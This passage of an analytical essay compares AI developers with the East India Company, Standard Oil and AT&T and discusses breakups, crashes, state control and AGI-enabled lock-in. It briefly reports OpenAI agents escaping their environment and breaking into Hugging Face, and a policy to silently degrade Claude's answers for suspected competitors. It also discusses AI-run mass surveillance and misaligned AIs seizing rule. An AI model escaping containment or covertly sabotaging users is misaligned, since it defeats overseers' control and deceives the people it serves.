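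The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602 with similar powers, met a similar end. Its finances never recovered from a war with Britain in the 1780s. The Dutch state took over its management in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799. The state inherited the company's debts and colonies, but Britain seized several of those colonies and kept some, including Ceylon and the Cape.

### Do today's technology companies resemble it?

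In a *New York Times* essay, translated into Italian as *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo*, Dalrymple (2026) argues that large technology companies have become as powerful, in many ways, as the East India Company was at its height. He points to their control of important routes and markets. Around 1710 the Dutch East India Company had about 72% of the shipping around the Cape. In 2025 SpaceX launched about 75% of the world's satellites, up from less than 10% in 2014. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", but that today's governments lack the nerve to do it.

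Some of Dalrymple's numbers are weaker evidence than they look. He says the British company controlled nearly three quarters of the shipping tonnage between Europe and Asia in 1820, but that figure may include other British ships, since Parliament had opened the India trade to competitors in 1813. He also compares Nvidia's market value, over $5 trillion, with Germany's GDP. GDP is what a country produces in one year, whereas a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Germany's government can also tax and conscript people, which Nvidia can't.

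Unlike any AI developer, the East India Company had a legal monopoly, and it could seize the goods of English merchants who traded in Asia without its permission. Competitors have repeatedly caught up with the leading AI developers. But the company's charter also had an expiry date, when Parliament could demand better terms for renewing it. An American corporation normally exists indefinitely, so Congress has no such date.

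The East India Company had more than 200,000 soldiers at its peak by Dalrymple's account, and some 260,000 by Mukunda's. Both say this was about twice the size of Britain's army. Dalrymple acknowledges that technology companies have no standing armies or territory, but argues that they are becoming part of the armed forces. In June 2025, for example, the US Army made senior executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. This may give their companies influence, but the executives joined the government's army, whereas the East India Company's soldiers swore loyalty to the company. Mukunda's suggestion that drones might make soldiers unnecessary is more worrying, because a company could then acquire military power without recruiting anyone.

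Territory mattered because it gave the company an income that didn't depend on satisfied customers: taxes that farmers in Bengal had to pay. An AI developer's business customers can cancel their subscriptions, unless they depend on the model so much that leaving would ruin them. The developer's data centres also stand on land that some government controls, and most are much easier for that government to reach than Calcutta was for ministers in London.

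The likeness is closest in politics. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single congressional primary in New York, backing different candidates. The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Joshua Ehrlich, a historian of the East India Company, draws another parallel (Ehrlich and Venkat, *CASI Deep Dive*), which is that technology giants present themselves as patrons of knowledge and have moved into science and education, long regarded as the state's responsibility. He argues that this raises old questions. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, suggests that today's companies may have less economic and military power than the East India Company but more cultural and political influence worldwide.

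Like the East India Company, AI developers depend on the state. The company needed the Royal Navy's protection, a charter and at least one large loan. AI developers need building permits, electricity, export licences and courts that enforce their contracts.

AI developers have grown far faster than the East India Company did. The Company existed for 165 years before it won the right to tax Bengal, and Parliament passed its first major Act to regulate it eight years later. Anthropic held a record share sale about five years after it was founded. If governments take as long to respond to AI developers as Parliament took to respond to the Company, the developers could be very different organizations by the time the first serious law takes effect.

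### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Within about ten years it refined roughly 90% of American oil. It shipped so much oil that railways gave it secret discounts, and it used its lower costs to undercut competitors and buy them out.

The first attempt to break up Standard Oil failed. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners controlled the group. The owners kept control by other means, and in 1899 they reorganised the group under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more favourable. The federal government sued in 1906. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that divided Standard Oil into 34 companies.

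By then Standard's share of American refining capacity had already fallen, from about 82% in 1899 to 64% in 1911. Prospectors had found huge oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California, far from Standard's base in the north-east, and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew up around them. Electric light was also replacing kerosene lamps, which had been Standard's main market.

The average decline over those twelve years was

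(82 − 64) / 12 = 1.5 percentage points a year

If Standard's share had kept falling at the same rate, it would have dropped below half in about 1920 without a court order. Some economists conclude that the government broke up a monopoly that competition was already ending. They may be right, but twelve years is a short period for predicting the next ten. Standard also owned most of the important pipelines and could have used its profits to buy up the newcomers.

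The order gave each Standard Oil shareholder shares in all the successor companies, in proportion to what they had held before. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, now owned about a quarter of each successor. Most of the successors had their own sales territories, and for several years they hardly competed with one another.

The owners also became richer. Most successor companies' share prices doubled within about a year, partly because Americans were buying cars and partly because investors could finally see their accounts. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about $900 million in 1913, according to his biographer Ron Chernow.

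Independent managers did make a difference. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana subsidiary, had developed a way to get about twice as much gasoline from a barrel of oil. Headquarters in New York considered the process too risky and refused to pay for it. After the break-up, the Indiana company's own directors approved it, and it became one of the most valuable inventions in the industry.

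Later mergers reunited much of Standard Oil but did not restore its dominance. The New York company merged with another successor in 1931 and eventually became Mobil. The New Jersey company became Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999. BP bought the Ohio and Indiana companies, and Chevron grew out of the California one. ExxonMobil produces only a few per cent of the world's oil, and governments own most of the largest reserves.

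### AT&T

AT&T also faced strong competition early on. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies appeared. By 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, to avoid an antitrust case, it agreed to connect the independent companies and to limit its purchases of them.

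For the next half-century, regulators mostly treated telephone service as a natural monopoly. By 1980 AT&T served about 80% of American telephones, made most of its own equipment and employed about a million people.

AT&T's case is hard to call overreach, because the company was profitable, its service was good, and its costs were under control. The resistance came from companies that wanted to compete with it. MCI, for example, could carry long-distance calls by microwave radio but needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, arguing that it used its control of local lines to hold back such competitors.

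AT&T settled in January 1982. Two years later its local networks became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance business, its factories and its research laboratory, Bell Labs. The settlement also let it enter the computer industry, which an earlier settlement had prohibited.

The breakup of AT&T separated the local networks, which were hard to duplicate, from long-distance service, where competition was possible. The regional companies had no long-distance business to favour, and they had to connect callers to every long-distance company on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to a little over half by the mid-1990s, and prices fell too.

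Most people still had no alternative for local service. The country now had seven large local telephone companies instead of one, but each had its own region, so a household in Chicago still had only one to choose from.

The regional companies soon began to merge. Congress loosened the restrictions on them in 1996, and ten years later three groups owned all seven. The company that had started as Southwestern Bell owned four, Verizon owned two and Qwest owned one. Suppose that the seven had been equal in size. The effective number of companies, the same measure that Taagepera used for states, then fell from 7 to

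1 / ((4/7)² + (2/7)² + (1/7)²) ≈ 2.3

In 2005 Southwestern Bell's successor bought AT&T for about $16 billion and took its name. AT&T's managers had kept the long-distance business in 1984 because they wrongly expected it to do better than local service.

The new AT&T was large but did not have the old company's monopoly. By then many people were giving up landlines for mobile phones, and cable companies sold telephone and internet service over their own wires. As in oil, the companies merged again after the market had changed.

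### Google and Meta

Standard Oil and AT&T are famous partly because the government succeeded in breaking them up. The Justice Department dropped a thirteen-year-old case against IBM on the same day that AT&T settled in January 1982. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to be split up, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later.

American authorities have since tried to break up Google twice and Meta once. So far they have failed each time, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes. Cases against Amazon and Apple have not yet gone to trial.

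In the first Google case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused in September 2025, writing that the government had "overreached" (ruling reprinted in Picker 2025, *Antitrust*). He ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts, including for its Gemini AI app, but he let Google keep paying for default placement.

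Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department argues in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) that Mehta was wrong to reject a ban on those payments. Google would therefore probably keep Chrome even if the government won. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

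The second case was about the software that sells advertising space on websites. Google runs both an exchange, where advertisers bid for the space, and the program that many publishers use to manage it. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together. On 2 September 2026 she refused to make Google sell the exchange, as Katz reported in *Google Avoids Breakup of Ad Tech Business in Antitrust Ruling* (2026).

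According to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Brinkema thought a sale would be too complicated and that rules could achieve the same result. She also objected that the government had not lined up a buyer. Montoya replies that buyers had shown interest but could not commit before examining the business, and that Google had a record of inventing new tactics whenever it gave up old ones.

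The rules for Google resemble the equal-access rules for telephone companies. Google has to connect its exchange to competitors' software and may not favour its own products when it places bids. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) calls this a significant victory. But in 1984 the regional telephone companies had no long-distance business to favour, whereas Google still owns both the exchange and products that use it, and still has the same reasons to favour itself. The rules also last only six years, instead of the fifteen the government asked for.

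The European Commission reached a different conclusion about the same conduct. It said that only a sale of part of Google's advertising business would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted Meta to give up Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case in 2025 because he found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, given competition from services such as TikTok and YouTube. The FTC is appealing, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The FTC had argued that Meta dominates a market for keeping up with friends and family, but Meta answers that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly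 Charges* (2026).

In all three cases, changing technology helped the company avoid a breakup. Boasberg relied on the rise of TikTok. Mehta thought AI might challenge Google in search, and Brinkema thought it might disrupt online advertising. If judges expect new technology to weaken a dominant company, they have less reason to break it up. Standard Oil was broken up in 1911 even though its market share was falling, but a leading AI developer might well avoid a breakup today, because its lawyers could point to competitors only a few months behind.

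These rulings don't show that courts can no longer break up a company. Appeal courts could still reverse the rulings, and the judges did order Google to change how it does business. Dalrymple blames a lack of political nerve, but the government asked for break-ups and judges refused.

### How each company's dominance ended

All three companies grew enormously, as the break-up argument predicts. Only the East India Company clearly overreached. Standard Oil and AT&T provoked resistance while they were still very profitable.

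| Company | First major curb | Loss of control | Years between | Who held the power next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1773 | 1858 | 85 | The British Crown |
| Standard Oil | 1892 | 1911 | 19 | 34 companies with the same owners |
| AT&T | 1913 | 1984 | 71 | Seven regional companies and a smaller AT&T |

None of the three companies broke up on its own. Standard Oil and AT&T split because the US government designed the successor companies and made each parent company accept them. The British government did not want to divide the East India Company's territory, either when the company ran out of money or when its soldiers rebelled, so power stayed concentrated.

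In all three cases, the state was stronger than the company. The East India Company's army was larger than Britain's, but it was months away by sea, and the company's directors lived in London under British law. The company needed money from Parliament in 1773 and British troops in 1857, and it could never realistically have fought a government takeover. An AI developer with comparable control over its own government's army would be in a much stronger position than any of these companies.

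Even a stronger state needs time to restrain a company. The Justice Department filed its search case against Google in October 2020, before Anthropic existed, and the appeal has still not been heard.

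## How an AI developer could split, fail or come under state control

An AI developer can lose its power without an antitrust case if its researchers leave and build a competitor, its investors stop covering its losses, or a government takes control of it.

### Researchers who leave

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues after disagreements about the company's direction, and early the next year they founded Anthropic. They took little with them except what they knew about training large models, but that was enough to start a rival, partly because California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to work for a competitor. Their first funding round raised $124 million. Within six years Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI.

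Most later departures have turned out differently.

| Start-up | Where its founders had worked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (2021) | Google | Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders in 2024 |
| Inflection AI (2022) | Google DeepMind, among others | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
| Mistral AI (2023) | Google DeepMind and Meta | It stayed independent, with money from the chip-machine maker ASML |
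| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI, among others | Meta hired its chief executive in 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | OpenAI, among others | Meta and OpenAI hired several of its founders |

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion within a year. Meta tried to buy the company, failed, and hired Sutskever's co-founder Daniel Gross instead. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines before it had a product. Its first product helped customers adapt open-weight models, which doesn't require training a frontier model. In January 2026, Thinking Machines' chief technology officer went back to OpenAI.

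These founders had far more money than Anthropic's did, but it bought less. Thinking Machines' $2 billion was 16 times Anthropic's first round four years earlier. Over four years, if the cost of training the best model grew 3.5-fold a year, it rose by a factor of

3.5⁴ ≈ 150

so the newer company could afford a much smaller part of what it would take to compete at the frontier.

Staff can also leave for a bigger company. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board gave way. If it hadn't, OpenAI would have lost most of its researchers to one of the richest companies in the world.

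Departures may matter less once AI does most of the research. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). But writing code is only part of research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

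Suppose 5% of a developer's researchers leave, and all its researchers contribute equally. If people do all the research, the company loses 5% of its research capacity. If AI does 26% of the work, the company loses 3.7%, and if AI does 95%, it loses 0.25%. To match the company's research capacity, the people who left would have to replace the AI workforce as well as their former colleagues.

A few researchers with unusually good judgement about what to try might become more valuable when they can direct thousands of AI workers. But AI is also getting better at judging what to try. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

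A new company could rent AI systems to do its research, as long as someone was willing to supply them. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system (*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*). Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Open-weight models are a safer option for new companies because nobody can withdraw them, and in December the best was about three months behind the leading models. New companies can therefore get AI researchers while good models are for sale or free to download. They would mostly lose this option if the leading developers kept their best models for their own research.

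So far, staff departures have produced one very successful competitor, some smaller ones, and many moves between large companies. This has made OpenAI less dominant, but it has spread power among only a handful of companies and has not given most people more say over AI.

### Running out of money

A developer can also fail because it spends more than it earns. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. Anthropic's lease on the Colossus 1 data centre costs $15 billion a year, so the $81.3 billion it raised from its share sale would cover that lease alone for less than five and a half years.

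How long a company like this can last without new investment depends on its cash and on the gap between its spending and its revenue. Imagine one with $80 billion in the bank that spends $100 billion a year and earns $60 billion:

80 / (100 − 60) = 2 years

If customers cut their spending by a quarter, revenue falls to $45 billion and the money lasts 17 months. The company could save itself by cutting $55 billion from research and new data centres, but then competitors would overtake it. A shortage of capital is therefore more likely to make a developer lose its lead than to shut it down suddenly.

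Investors used to think a funding shortage was unlikely, the writer Liaquat Ahamed explains in Fortune (2026). Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were financing much of the AI boom out of profits, and people expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise what they needed from share sales or Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds.

Investors' confidence in AI weakened in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Chip stocks fell further, with their main index losing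 a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq was slightly below its level of a month earlier.

This is still much milder than the dot-com crash, in which the Nasdaq lost over three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002. The strongest companies could still raise money, as Anthropic did when it completed its record share sale in the same November.

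### Who would gain from a crash

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, expects a crash to increase concentration. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he compares the AI industry with the American railways and warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a bust unless regulators act first.

The history of railways supports this. Ahamed counts three booms and busts in railway building between 1869 and 1896, with spending in the largest boom peaking at nearly 5% of GDP. The crash of 1873 ruined more than a hundred railways and began a five-year depression (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of US railway mileage (Kshirsagar, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*). The banker J.P. Morgan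 assembled one of the largest systems, the Southern Railway, out of bankrupt lines, but he did so in 1894, after a later crash. The consolidation therefore took a generation and more than one bust.

AI developers could consolidate faster, because they rent much of their compute from competitors. A developer that couldn't pay its bills would owe much of the money to companies like Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have the cash to buy it and the data centres to run its models.

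The opposite view is that a crash would help newcomers by leaving cheap equipment behind. Fierce Network's *America's AI bubble consolation prize* notes that the railway mania ruined investors but left railways that industry kept using, and that the dot-com crash left surplus optical fibre. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026), a consultant's forecast, also compares AI with fibre and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. Power over compute would then pass partly to owners who don't train models and have a strong incentive to rent to anyone.

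Kshirsagar doubts that AI will leave much worth buying. Railway tracks lasted for decades, whereas Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. A newcomer that bought old chips would compete with companies using new ones.

This may be too pessimistic about old chips. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a two-year-old chip is a better buy than a new one whenever it sells for less than

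1 / 1.49² ≈ 0.45

or 45% of its original price, leaving aside its higher electricity use. In a real crash, prices might fall well below that. The buildings and power connections would also last much longer than the chips. The weak point of the case for newcomers is that everyone can bid for cheap equipment, and after a crash the largest companies would have the most cash to bid with.

Kshirsagar also argues that, after consolidation, AI companies could keep more of the gains than railway owners did. Railway owners could not keep most of the gains from their railways because regulators eventually limited their rates, and because the owners couldn't see which farms were doing best and rarely went into farming themselves. An AI company can see which of its customers' products are popular and launch its own versions. No regulator limits its prices, though competition might. Kshirsagar sees open-weight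 models as the main exception, because a crash can't take away a model that people have already downloaded.

A crash could also shift power between countries. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argued that a crash might speed up China's rise. That argument partly relied on language models reaching a plateau, which they have not done, but it doesn't need that premise. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier on much smaller budgets, so they might lose less if capital became scarce.

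Financial failure would probably leave fewer, richer holders of power. Open-weight models and independent data-centre owners could make it easier for smaller companies to use AI after a crash, but most of those companies still could not afford to train the best models.

The government might instead rescue a failing developer. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse such a rescue. Rescues often give the state some control, as Parliament's loan to the East India Company did. In 2008 the US government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for saving it, but it sold the last of its shares four years later.

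### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Governments can intervene before a company fails. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic change its terms for selling Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These two restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the model.

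On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or might instead declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

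Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. The California court suspended the ban and one of the designations in March, and the government's procurement agency restored Anthropic's products in early April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the needs of an army at war, MeriTalk reported.

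The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August the California court held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The judge noted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the department was running it, and that officials had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a danger. On 25 September the Washington court ruled, by two votes to one, that a 2018 procurement law allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department wanted.

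The two courts considered partly different dangers. A developer may be unable to change a model the army already has, but it still trains the next one. A government that depends on a developer's models therefore has reason to worry about the developer's intentions, whether or not this government acted rightly.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now Anthropic remains excluded from defence work, while the California ruling protects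 its other business.

The department did not get Claude without restrictions, and Anthropic lost a customer that had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That was a small loss for a company of Anthropic's size. The ban on dealing with defence contractors was much more dangerous, because those contractors include some of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute. A court order stopped the ban, and the government obeyed it.

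The department also needed Anthropic to some extent. Goldman (2026) reported that Claude was still central to the American campaign in Iran a week after the ban. But Hegseth could tell Amodei that other companies would sell without conditions. The government would have less leverage over a developer that was far ahead of all its competitors, and more reason to take it over.

### What powers a government has

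The Defense Production Act of 1950, the law Hegseth mentioned, lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. It is much less clear that the government could use the act to make a developer train a different model or drop its terms of use, and no court has decided this.

The US government has seized private companies before. It ran the country's railways from the end of 1917 until March 1920, then returned them to their owners. But in 1952, when President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. A permanent takeover would also require the government to pay the owners a fair price, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading developer.

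Congress could remove these obstacles, but proposals for nationalisation, such as the one on Schneier on Security, have not become law. Neither has the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

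The administration has so far preferred agreements. On 29 September Trump and the companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

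An auditor can find out what a company is doing, which a government would need to know before intervening. But the accord doesn't transfer control to anyone, and a company can break a voluntary commitment without breaking the law. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), the former regulator Wheeler argues for ensuring that developers' decisions serve the public interest.

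The US government is still stronger than any AI developer. In an afternoon, it can order its agencies to stop buying from a developer, and Congress could prohibit the developer's main activity. No developer can do anything comparable to the government. But officials have to act through courts and Congress, and they increasingly depend on developers' products, so they have had to bargain.

Nationalisation would concentrate the developer's power in the state, which would probably be more powerful than the company had been. A temporary takeover like that of the railways would eventually return power to the same owners. Audits and procurement bans neither split the developer nor put it under state control. A ban on superintelligence would leave existing companies in place but stop them from building the technology that might make one of them dominant, at least if other countries observed it too.

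### Would safety rules entrench the leaders?

Some of the strongest calls for government action now come from inside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The petition asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. That summer, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then wrote that no lab understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

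No developer wants to slow down alone, because competitors a few months behind would overtake it. An agreement would solve this, but competitors who agree to limit output may be breaking antitrust law. The companies have therefore sought an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request a ruse.

Critics suspect that a slowdown would mainly protect the companies already in front. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the concern that a freeze would consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. The economist Francesco Bianchi, quoted in The Executive Brief, says a freeze is convenient for a market leader. Luis Garicano, another economist quoted there, expects fear of open-weight models to lead to a system that allows only "trusted developers". Konwinski accepts that advanced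 AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He proposes a public research commons with its own frontier-scale compute, so that more people can look for mistakes.

Compliance costs can favour large companies even when nobody intends it. If an audit costs $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies, though an exemption is harder to defend if a small company's model is just as dangerous as a large one's.

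Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the leading companies have the most to lose from one, because it would hold back the feedback loop in AI research that might put them too far ahead for rivals to catch up. A rule that suits the leading companies may still make a dangerous accident less likely, so their motives don't settle whether a slowdown is a good idea.

A rule's effect on the leader's advantage depends on what the rule limits. In the earlier example, the leader is three months ahead while capability grows tenfold a year, which makes it about 1.8 times as capable as the follower. If governments cap capability and the leader has reached the cap, the follower catches up in three months. If they instead slow everyone equally, so that capability grows 3.2-fold a year, the leader remains 1.8 times as capable and the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present level. If they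 license only companies that already have frontier models, the follower may never be allowed to catch up.

A ceiling would therefore spread power among more developers, as long as the leader didn't secretly exceed it. Licensing would keep power where it is and let the government decide who may compete.

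## Whether AGI would remove the historical causes of collapse

A government can protect a company with licences only while the government survives, and the empires in Ciliberti's data lasted 298 years on average. Power gained in the AGI transition could last much longer than that only if something stopped whatever usually ends states.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove the historical causes of collapse. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to build one. Their claim depends on two large conditions. Someone must have learned to make AI reliably pursue an intended goal, which is the unsolved alignment problem, and the institution must already have military and economic dominance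 that nobody can contest.

### Storing a goal, carrying it out and defending it

The argument starts with memory. Writing preserves ideas, but it leaves out most of what the writer thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma they didn't foresee. An institution with AGI could store an entire mind and consult it whenever it needed a ruling. This might be an AI that had spent years learning exactly what the founders wanted, or possibly a digital copy of a founder's brain.

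Digital storage can also be made almost free of errors by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. Suppose each copy of some piece of data has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail together, and with eleven copies at least six must fail:

3 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0003

462 × 0.01⁶ ≈ 0.0000000005

Eleven copies reduce the risk from one in a hundred to about one in two billion. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them on different continents.

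The institution also needs staff who will carry out the stored goal. People always have other desires, such as status or survival, but the institution's owners could test an AI in thousands of simulated crises, inspect its internal computations and reset it to an earlier state. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment, because human-level AI would be enough and its goals would only have to be close to the founders' goals. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive alignment methods, because no competitor would overtake it.

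Finally, the institution has to defend itself. It could keep spare copies of everything it needs around the world, and energy supplies that would outlast the years of darkness after a large asteroid impact. It could even assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people would have cost

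$10 × 8,760 hours × 8 billion ≈ $700 trillion a year

or about six times the output of the world economy. If chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the cost would fall to 1% of today's world output in about 16 years. Finnveden and colleagues expect that much less surveillance would do. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unoccupied parts of space.

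They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure about the staff. If alignment fails, they think AI systems with unintended goals are more likely to end up ruling the world than to leave ordinary human politics in place. The developer would then lose its power, but other people wouldn't necessarily gain any.

Finnveden and colleagues explain why history is a poor guide here by listing four things that have brought down governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technology that favours new values, and internal rebellion. The list isn't meant to be complete, and the causes overlap.

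### Foreign intervention

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. The Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also change a country without invading. Japan had almost completely given up guns, but it took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

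A power that ruled the whole world would face no foreign threats. But AGI would not create such a power by itself, and the two sides disagree in large part about whether it would let one company or country dominate everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one.

There could instead be several holders of AGI, each with an AI workforce that never ages. Robin Hanson, who doubted in 2008 that any one AI project would pull far ahead, raises this objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a book review on his blog Overcoming Bias. He finds a world of competing immortals easy to imagine, and points out that bacteria compete fiercely and that biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal.

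Rivalry might not prevent lock-in, however. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise that none of them could later abandon. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, describes a coercive version, in which one state threatens others into recognising its regime permanently. Power would then stay in the same few hands. But each party would first have to be satisfied that the enforcing AI was not secretly loyal to another, and a party with weaker AI might be unable to check.

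### Ageing and death

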